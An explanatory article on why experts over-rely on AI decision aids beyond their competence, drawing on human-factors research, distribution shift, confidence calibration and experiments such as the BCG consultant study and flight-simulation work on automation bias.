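# Over-reliance on AI decision aids beyond their competence in military and business settings

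## What does it mean to rely on an AI decision aid beyond its competence?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that recommends, ranks or summarises while a person makes the decision. Military staffs use them to sift intelligence and compare courses of action, and companies use them to draft advice, assess loan applications and forecast sales. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its performance in a given case warrants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about the problem in the 1990s, when the machines were mostly autopilots and plant controllers. It now affects officers, analysts, consultants, lawyers and managers, who know their own fields but still sometimes rely on a system in situations it cannot handle.

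Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters sorts satellite images using a system that labels each site and gives a confidence score. The developers tested it on three thousand sites, nearly all in dry, open country, and it labelled 95% correctly. The analyst opens an image of a walled compound in a flooded river delta, and the system labels it "munitions depot, 97%". She has forty more sites to label before the evening briefing, a second satellite pass would take a day to arrange, and her section chief wants the system's label on every report, so she enters the label and moves on.

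Nobody had tested the system on river deltas, so the compound is an out-of-scope case (one outside the system's competence), even if the building turns out to be a depot. The day's wait for another satellite pass is part of the verification cost, meaning the time, effort and access an independent check would take. The section chief's rule is mandated use. Whether the analyst over-relied on the system depends on how often it gets deltas right and how often she would get them right without it.

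### Where competence ends

The system is a decision aid because the analyst can refuse its label. A trading program that places its own orders acts alone, so nobody checks for errors before they take effect. With an aid, somebody can, and organisations often count on that person as the safeguard. However, the line between aiding a decision and making it is blurred. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation broadly enough to include technology that only selects data, and selecting data is already a good part of deciding. If a system ranks 400 sites and the analyst has time for only the top 40, the ranking determines which 360 go unreviewed. Similarly, an officer with ten seconds to veto a recommendation formally makes the decision but in practice has little influence over it.

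A system's competence is the range of tasks, inputs and conditions in which tests or a track record have shown that it performs well enough for the decision at hand. A label that is right four times in five may be good enough for choosing which images to open first, but it is far too unreliable to justify an air strike. A system might also perform well on images of river deltas, but deltas are outside its competence until somebody checks.

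An AI system's range of competence can also be uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for the system. Particular gaps can also close within months, so the limits a user learned on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

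The delta compound was beyond the system's competence because the input was unfamiliar. In a review of military decision support, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders more generally that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

Stale or missing data cause errors in a different way. Suppose the next image shows a desert warehouse, the kind of site the system handled well, but the picture is fourteen months old and a furniture maker has since bought the building. The label is correct for the image but out of date. The input looks normal, and no test of how well the system reads images would have caught the problem. In military settings, CSET lists uneven sensor coverage, deception by opponents, and scarce combat data as sources of this problem.

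Users can also assume that a system has a function it lacks. The analyst's 97% refers to the type of building. A commander who takes it for the probability that the depot is in use, or that striking it would be lawful, is relying on an assessment that no person or system has made. The risk grows with flexible systems that lack well-defined uses, which CSET says can confuse operators. It also grows with questions such as what an enemy will do next, where some uncertainty will remain however good the system is.

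Drivers sometimes assume that driver-assistance software can do the driving for them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. Autopilot requires the driver to stay attentive, but this driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In the preceding weeks, Tesla's own president, who almost certainly understood the product, had tested it and missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Autopilot is not strictly a decision aid, but the mistake about its function is the same, and the president's lapse suggests that knowing a system's limits only partly protects against over-relying on it.

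### Errors, habits and trust

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring a system more than its performance on the case warrants. Both terms compare a person's behaviour with the system's performance. Researchers use other terms for the person's state of mind.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The analyst shows it if she would normally have looked at the fencing and the access road but skipped both because a label was already there. Kahn and colleagues use the term more broadly, for over-reliance on automated systems. The narrower sense is more useful here because it refers to one specific cause of over-reliance. People also over-rely for other reasons, such as a supervisor's order.

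Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, separates two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the analyst does if the compound is really a pumping station. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the system had passed over a real depot that morning and the analyst had missed it for that reason, she would have made an omission error. Quite possibly nobody would have found out, because an omission leaves no decision to review. People who make both kinds of error may still do better with the aid than without it. In one of Skitka's flight-simulation experiments, students with a monitoring aid made both kinds but still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

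Complacency is checking a system less often than its error rate calls for, whereas automation bias concerns how someone handles a particular recommendation. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Having to check forty sites before a briefing would create these conditions. The word unfairly suggests a lazy temperament. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers caught only 18.7%.

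The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, rejecting automated advice even when one knows it to be better than the alternative. For example, a colleague who was embarrassed when the system mislabelled a grain silo might now ignore it on desert sites too, where it is clearly more accurate than he is. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits, though the operators may not have known the controllers were better.

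Ideally, both analysts would have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability; overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. They define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. An analyst could have an accurate view of the system's average performance and apply it equally to deserts and deltas. Her trust would then be right on average but wouldn't help her judge when to rely on the system.

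### Over-trust and mandated use

Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance, which people blur in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, so a person can rely on a system they do not trust.

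In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is their term for over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. The term does not imply malice. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. When real faults are rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false, and people will ignore the alarm if its designers haven't accounted for this.

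Designers and managers commit abuse, whereas operators commit misuse and disuse. Designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly responsible for an operator's bad habits.

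The concept of mandated use grew out of that idea. Use is mandated when superiors order it, set targets that require it, or remove the alternatives. Mandated use is not always abuse, since a manager can require staff to use an excellent system within its competence and give them time to check it. The older scheme defined "use" as voluntary and put the manager's contribution in a separate category, so the section chief's rule fits neither category.

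People come to follow a system beyond its competence by an over-trust route or a mandated route. On the over-trust route, the analyst believes the system is more reliable on this compound than it is. On the mandated route, she may strongly doubt the label but enter it anyway because the rule requires it or because she has no time to check. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the similar example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but consciously decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

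Trusting a system too much and being unable to act on its known limits overlap in practice, since a deadline that prevents checking also deprives people of experience that might teach them when to doubt the system. The file looks the same in both cases, showing only that the analyst accepted the label. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a course on the system's limits may help an analyst who trusts it too much but does nothing for one who already knows the limits and isn't allowed to act on them.

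### When following is a mistake

All the definitions of over-reliance depend on the word "warrants", and a calculation with invented figures shows how much. Suppose the system is right in 95% of in-scope cases and 60% of out-of-scope cases, while the expert working alone is right in 80% of both. One case in ten is out of scope, and all errors are equally serious.

Following the system every time gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. Working alone gives 80%. If the expert follows the system on all in-scope cases and decides all out-of-scope cases herself, she gets 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%. Blind following is therefore not always foolish, since here it is 11.5 points better than working alone and only two points worse than sorting the cases perfectly.

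The accuracy of always following the aid depends on the share of cases that are out of scope. If that share is *q*, accuracy is 95% minus 35 points times *q*, which falls below the expert's 80% once *q* passes 15/35, or about 43%. A headquarters that shifts its attention from the desert to the delta could pass that threshold in a week with no change to the software.

Most experts sometimes override the system and use their own answer. When the analyst does this on an out-of-scope case, her chance of being right rises by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. When she does it on an in-scope case, her chance falls by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. Because in-scope cases are nine times as common, overriding improves her overall accuracy only if she overrides out-of-scope cases at more than 9 × 15/20 = 6.75 times the rate for in-scope ones. If she overrides 5% of in-scope cases and 30% of out-of-scope cases,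 her accuracy is 91.4%, slightly below the 91.5% she would get by never overriding. If she overrides 60% of out-of-scope cases instead, her accuracy is 92.0%.

| Share of cases out of scope | Always following | Perfect division of labour | How many times as often she must doubt out-of-scope cases to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 74 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 6.75 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 1.75 |
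| 43% | 80.0% | 88.6% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 0.5 |

The expert needs to be able to tell in-scope cases from out-of-scope ones. General scepticism isn't enough, and it does harm when out-of-scope cases are rare. The top row is troubling because, when these cases are very rare, her doubts improve average accuracy only if she can tell the cases apart almost flawlessly, so the average gives her little reason to keep looking. But average accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, which makes it the wrong thing to maximise if the one delta compound in a hundred houses a clinic. The calculation also assumes that her doubts fall at random within each group of cases. An expert who can recognise a particular wrong answer will do better than these figures.

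Whether a person can spot an AI system's error depends partly on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the system if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when errors are systematic. Errors that cluster in out-of-scope cases are systematic, at least for a person who can recognise that a case is out of scope.

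The same figures show why one bad outcome does not prove over-reliance. If 10% of 1,000 cases are out of scope, an expert who always follows the system makes 85 errors. Of these, 45 fall on in-scope cases, where following was the better policy. Of the 100 out-of-scope cases, 60 turn out fine, although she would have done better on average by deciding out-of-scope cases herself. Investigators who start from a disaster examine one of the 85 errors and none of those 60 cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the strategy behind it. Grading by strategy is fairer but much harder, because it requires estimating how well the system and the person each perform on cases of that kind.

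### Putting a number on appropriate reliance

Experimenters can record many decisions and know the right answer to each, which investigators in an inquiry usually cannot. They commonly count reliance as appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this measure can mistake coincidence for appropriate reliance, because when a person and a system agree on the right answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system.

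As a remedy, they have people decide twice, before and after seeing the advice, and count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They then calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both ratios.

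Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the system was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw plain advice gave up their own answer in 29.6% of cases when the advice was right (their relative AI reliance) and in 28.1% when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%). This is about what one would see if they switched at random. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could pick out wrong advice to a high degree, but a high self-reliance score can simply reflect stubbornness, so the two ratios need to be read together.

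In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) mathematically separate how much people rely on a system from whether they rely on it in the right cases. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare this with the reliance level of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies on the system if their level is above this benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

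The baseline is the better result from always following the system or always following the person, which is 91.5% in the invented example. The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve, which is 93.5% if they can learn only whether a case is in scope. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between the benchmark and what people actually achieve into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it at about the right rate but on the wrong cases.

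The analyst's case illustrates the split if we treat the share of cases on which she sets the system aside as a stand-in for the formal reliance level. If she sets it aside in one case in ten, the ideal number, but picks those cases at random, her accuracy is 0.9 × 91.5% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.35%. This is lower than the 91.5% she would get by always following the system. The entire shortfall of 3.15 points is discrimination loss, which would be missed by checking only how often she followed the system.

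Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but correcting how often they did so would have gained them very little. Most of their losses came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Because the measure is based on payoffs, it can also account for some errors being more serious than others, which the simple accuracy figures above cannot.

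Researchers have not settled on a single measure of over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies with objective measures. Ten used the common measure, ten used the two-decision approach, and two used a third approach, which assesses whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. A case in which a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliance under the common measure, but Schemmer and colleagues' two-decision approach excludes it. Rates of over-reliance from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

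Scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately at least guards against the worst misreadings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall gain alone could have been mistaken for better detection of wrong advice. A larger limitation is that this body of research may not apply to experts, since the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

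## Why is it hard to see that a case lies outside what the system can do?

Overriding an AI decision aid improves an expert's results only if she can tell which cases it handles badly. The system's output often gives her little help, because its answer to a case it can't handle looks like any other. Her experience with people can also mislead her about which tasks are hard for a machine.

### Learned regularities and changed conditions

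Most AI decision aids rely on machine learning. Developers collect past cases with known answers, such as satellite images that analysts have labelled. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The program keeps any pattern that improves the match, even if it is irrelevant. If most munitions depots in the training images have double fences and stand on pale soil, the model may use both to identify depots, though soil colour has nothing to do with munitions.

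The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. Such clues can work well within one hospital, for instance if emergency patients usually go to the same machine, but may be worthless at another.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when the analyst's system moves from deserts to river deltas. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* lists job titles, diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, as examples. A bank faces concept shift in a recession, when applicants are more likely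 to default than applicants with the same income and debts were the year before.

The software keeps running under either kind of shift. The model multiplies and adds the numbers that make up the image, as it does for every image, and returns a label from its list. Unless developers add a separate check, nothing tests whether the image resembles the training images. *Failing Loudly*, a study of methods for detecting shift, notes that one might hope for warnings from well-designed software, but that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

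Users can still discover the failure from its consequences if these arrive soon enough. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* argues that machine learning is best suited to services such as translation and web search, where new data continually update the model and no single decision carries high stakes. By contrast, a company deciding whether to buy a competitor makes one high-stakes decision and may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

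Test results offer less protection than they seem to. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) warns that relying on fixed test sets inflates estimates of how accurate a model will be in use. An average score can also hide poor performance on one kind of case. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 sites used to test the analyst's system were under snow, and that it mislabelled half of them. It could still score 95% overall by getting about 96% of the others right, and nobody reading the overall score would suspect a problem with snow. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes OODSelect, a method researchers have developed for finding such groups of cases. It can only find them in data that somebody has collected and labelled, so the analyst could not have used it to discover the problem with deltas.

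### How a confidence score can stay high

A confidence score like the 97% beside the analyst's label often stays high when the image is strange, because of the way many models calculate it. People would expect it to drop, so they can mistake it for a direct warning system.

A typical classifier computes a score for each label on its list and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the first label's share is e^*s*₁ divided by the sum of e^*s* over all the labels. Only labels on the list receive a share, so a model that has learned only "depot" and "warehouse" will divide the full 100 percent between those two when it is shown a pumping station.

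With two labels, the percentage depends only on the gap between their scores, and a gap of 3.5 gives 97%. An image that scores 9.5 for "depot" and 6.0 for "warehouse" therefore gets the same 97% as one that scores 1.5 and −2.0. The low scores in the second case may be a sign that the image looks little like a depot or a warehouse, but converting the scores to a percentage discards that information.

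A model's confidence can even rise as cases become less like its training data. In a very simple model, every 100 metres of perimeter wall might add 0.7 to the gap in favour of "depot". If the longest wall in the training images was 500 metres, that wall gives a gap of 3.5 and a confidence of 97%. A delta compound with a kilometre of flood wall then gets a gap of 7 and a confidence of 99.9%, because the model applies the same rule to walls longer than any in its training images. Larger models compute their scores in more complicated ways, but they can also extrapolate badly.

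Developers can adjust the percentages so that the system is right on about 97% of the test cases it marks 97%. That adjustment holds for the mix of cases in the test. If the system is right on only 60% of the delta images it marks 97%, a test without delta images will not reveal this.

In an online study in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants found medical predictions with a low confidence score less trustworthy and were less willing to act on them. A score that drops on unfamiliar data could therefore help users a good deal, while one that stays high gives them a reason not to check. However, *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people trusted incorrect recommendations even when they had information indicating that the system was not confident. Knowing a lot about machine learning did not prevent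 this.

### Why wrong answers read well

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually shows no confidence score. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, based on patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. Nearly all of that text helps it learn grammar, tone and the layout of a professional memo, but a particular fact about a mid-sized company may appear once or never. The model can therefore write an answer that sounds expert even when it lacks the relevant information, without the vagueness or hesitation that often reveals such a gap in a human colleague.

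In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge from the text alone whether a model's answer is correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read each model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which ordinary users do not see.

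They scored both sets of estimates by how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while the estimates of the 122 people who saw ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. So the models contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the people reading the explanations.

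Among a further 179 participants, who saw explanations of varying length and certainty, longer explanations raised confidence in the model's answers without improving people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People trusted answers less when the explanation began by admitting uncertainty. When the researchers selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people better estimated whether the model was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they had good reason to doubt the model's. Experts have that knowledge in their own field, so these figures probably overstate the problem for experts who read closely there, but they may be a fair guide to what happens when experts work outside it.

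Newer models' stated confidence still doesn't match their accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, although reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates. Users could therefore learn from routine work that a model's stated confidence is, if anything, too low, and wrongly assume the same in a difficult case, where it tends to be too high.

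### Judging a machine by human skill

Employers infer what people can do from a small sample of their work. A candidate who can value a company can almost certainly add a column of figures, because people usually learn the simpler skill first and need it for the harder one. Job interviews and professional examinations depend on this kind of inference. It is much weaker for an AI model, because the model's abilities depend on its training data and methods.

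*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting boundary as a jagged frontier. A single piece of work can include tasks on both sides of it. A consultant might get an excellent market segmentation from a model and then, in the same hour, a wrong answer about which of the client's brands to invest in.

Some experimental evidence shows that people generalise too readily from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed for each task but differed between tasks. In each of 30 trials, participants chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

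Participants carried their opinion of the system from one task to the next. For each additional 10 points in their estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone whose estimate had risen by 30 points during grammar checking would thus begin travel planning with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Success at one task is some evidence that a system is well made, so a modest carry-over is reasonable. How much depends on how closely the system's abilities are linked, which users rarely know.

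Participants also learned slowly within each task, changing their estimates by only about half as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) required. Suppose an analyst believes a system is 90% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen it get nine of ten cases right. She then sees it get five of ten cases of a new kind right. Her estimate should fall to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If she changes it by only half as much, it falls to 80%, and if her own accuracy is 75%, she will keep following the system when she should have stopped.

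Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without feedback on a system's performance, people judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is a sensible check on basic competence. But experts tend to feel sure about familiar cases, where the system is also likely to do well, so they learn little from that agreement about cases outside what the system can do.

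People also rely more on algorithmic advice, relative to advice from other people, as a task becomes more difficult. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found this in three online experiments. Relying more on the system is reasonable if the task is hard only for people. But if the task is hard because the case is unusual, the system may also perform poorly, and people then rely on it more just as its advice gets worse.

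### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on skilled professionals who use AI for tasks both within and beyond its abilities. They released the results as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below managerial level. Good performance could count towards their bonuses.

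The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half the consultants (385) developed a new shoe through 18 short tasks that were within GPT-4's abilities, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated more than 30% higher.

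The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed how they should read the figures. GPT-4 tended to get the answer wrong when given the materials and instructions, while consultants usually got it right.

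| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Relative to the group without AI, the share of correct answers was 16% lower in one GPT-4 group and 29% lower in the other. Most of the consultants who would have been right on their own were therefore still right with GPT-4, so the result does not show that experts blindly follow AI. But some did worse with it even though nobody had required them to accept its output and the task was close to their daily work. The group given guidance on using GPT-4 did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. Advice on how to get more out of a tool may encourage people to use it where they shouldn't.

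Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. AI added 1.4 to 1.8 points to the coherence scores of wrong answers, after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier performance. That would put them at around 7, above the average of about 6 for correct answers written without AI. A partner who judged these memos by the quality of the argument might well have preferred the wrong AI-assisted ones to the correct ones written without AI.

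All the experiment's evidence of harm comes from a single task, which the researchers and BCG had refined through several rounds of testing until GPT-4 could not do it without substantial human guidance. The results show what can happen when an expert uses a system on such a task, but they do not measure how often consultants encounter one. The participants were also early in their careers. Each consultant took part in only one half of the experiment, so those who chose the wrong brand had not just watched GPT-4 succeed at the shoe tasks. Their mistakes may reflect earlier experience with such systems, the persuasiveness of the answer, or the appeal of finishing sooner.

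### Do people notice that a case is unfamiliar?

In the brand task, the whole assignment was outside the system's abilities. More often, unfamiliar cases are mixed in with familiar ones, as deltas are among deserts. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recreated this situation by training simple models on part of a dataset and testing them on all of it. One model predicted whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. The first was trained only on defendants aged 25 or older and the second only on those aged 26 or older, so younger defendants were unfamiliar cases. A third model predicted people's professions from online biographies and was trained only on longer ones.

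For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Only some saw the model's predictions. The table gives the accuracy of the models and of people working without help.

| Task | Familiar: model | Familiar: people | Unfamiliar: model | Unfamiliar: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
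| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

All three models got worse on unfamiliar cases, but only the model in the first task did worse than unaided people, by less than a point. Following the profession model was still the better policy on short biographies. An unfamiliar case is therefore a reason to reconsider how much to rely on a system, though it may still be right to keep relying on it.

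Liu and colleagues hoped that people would be better at spotting errors in unfamiliar cases. In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. However, the same drop appeared among participants who never saw the predictions. A simpler explanation is that people's own guesses happened to match the model's errors less often for young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop was statistically significant in two of the three groups that worked without predictions but in only one of the three that saw them.

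With biographies, people who saw the predictions showed no such drop and, if anything, agreed with the model slightly more on the short ones. Liu and colleagues think participants may have turned to the model because the short texts gave them too little to decide confidently on their own. The model was also less accurate on these texts. Most of the extra agreement was with correct predictions, so it did little harm. But on short biographies, people who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones significantly more often than people who did not, which is fairly direct evidence that the advice led them into errors.

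These participants were not judges or recruiters, and the models were far simpler than current systems. An experienced judge might know immediately that age matters, but she would still need to find out that the model's training data included no one under 25.

A shift to a new kind of question does not always make results worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) worked out how best to weight human and AI forecasts on some topics, then applied those weights to a new topic. On some topics the results were little or no worse, and on one group of questions about prices the transferred weights did better than weights fitted to those questions. On others the results changed, sometimes along with large changes in how the human and AI forecasts were related. A team's rule for when to trust the machine may therefore stop working on a new kind of question, even if the rule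 was right before.

### Would better models solve the problem?

Newer models have long since surpassed those in these experiments. GPT-4 of April 2023 is several generations old, and a current model might well read the interview notes correctly and recommend the right brand. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. One could object that over-reliance beyond a system's competence is therefore a temporary problem that will shrink as competence grows.

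If people use both for the same decisions, a system that fails in one case in a thousand does less damage than one that fails in one in ten. If the more reliable system also outperforms the expert on nearly everything, following it is usually the best policy, and some of what now looks like over-reliance will no longer be a mistake.

Many argue that better models can handle more cases but make the remaining failures harder to anticipate. This is partly because users see fewer failures when they test a system. Suppose a user tries a system on 30 cases before deciding how far to trust it. If it fails in 10% of cases, there is a 4% chance that she sees no failures. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is 74%, and at 0.1% it is 97%. At that last rate, she would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. These figures assume that failures are spread evenly across cases.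 If they are concentrated in a kind of case she has not met, testing more ordinary cases will not reveal them.

Evidence also suggests that the conditions for the problem persist in newer systems. In 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still found leading systems uneven, and Moore found that they were still overconfident on hard tasks. Biswas and colleagues' results suggest how a good record on some tasks could inflate people's trust in a system on others, although the study used a simulated system and everyday tasks. Older research on automation also suggests that people check a system less when it is highly reliable.

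The claim that experts will handle a better model's rare failures worse than a weaker model's common ones is still based mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. To test it, researchers would need to give similar professionals successive generations of a model, on cases that each generation gets wrong, and compare how many errors they catch. The consultant experiment used one model and one task outside that model's abilities, so it cannot show a trend. The claim that total harm will grow is even more speculative, because it assumes that organisations will start using better systems for more serious decisions faster than the failure rate falls.

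Some failures will also persist however much the model improves, such as the one caused by the outdated image of the desert warehouse. A better system might flag the image's age, but somebody would still have to supply a newer image or check the property records.

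## Why do trained experts accept advice that is wrong?

An analyst who mislabels an unfamiliar delta compound has no warning on her screen that the label is wrong. But in some experiments, many participants followed wrong advice even though they had the correct information in front of them and knew it was more reliable than the advice.

Trained experts accept wrong advice for different reasons. One person may never look at the evidence, while another looks at it after the system's answer has already swayed them. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because organisations tend to respond to it with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

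### Advice as a shortcut

The best-known experiment on omission and commission errors is a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. This half knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

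In 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design, although the students with the aid still did better overall.

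Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors. On average, students thought that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were, yet they still followed it when a glance at a gauge would have shown that it was wrong.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. They attribute such errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Pressing the button that the aid names takes one step. Reading the gauge and working out what to do takes several, and usually leads to the same button. A person may take the shortcut without believing that the aid is better than the gauge, as long as the aid is easier to use and right most of the time.

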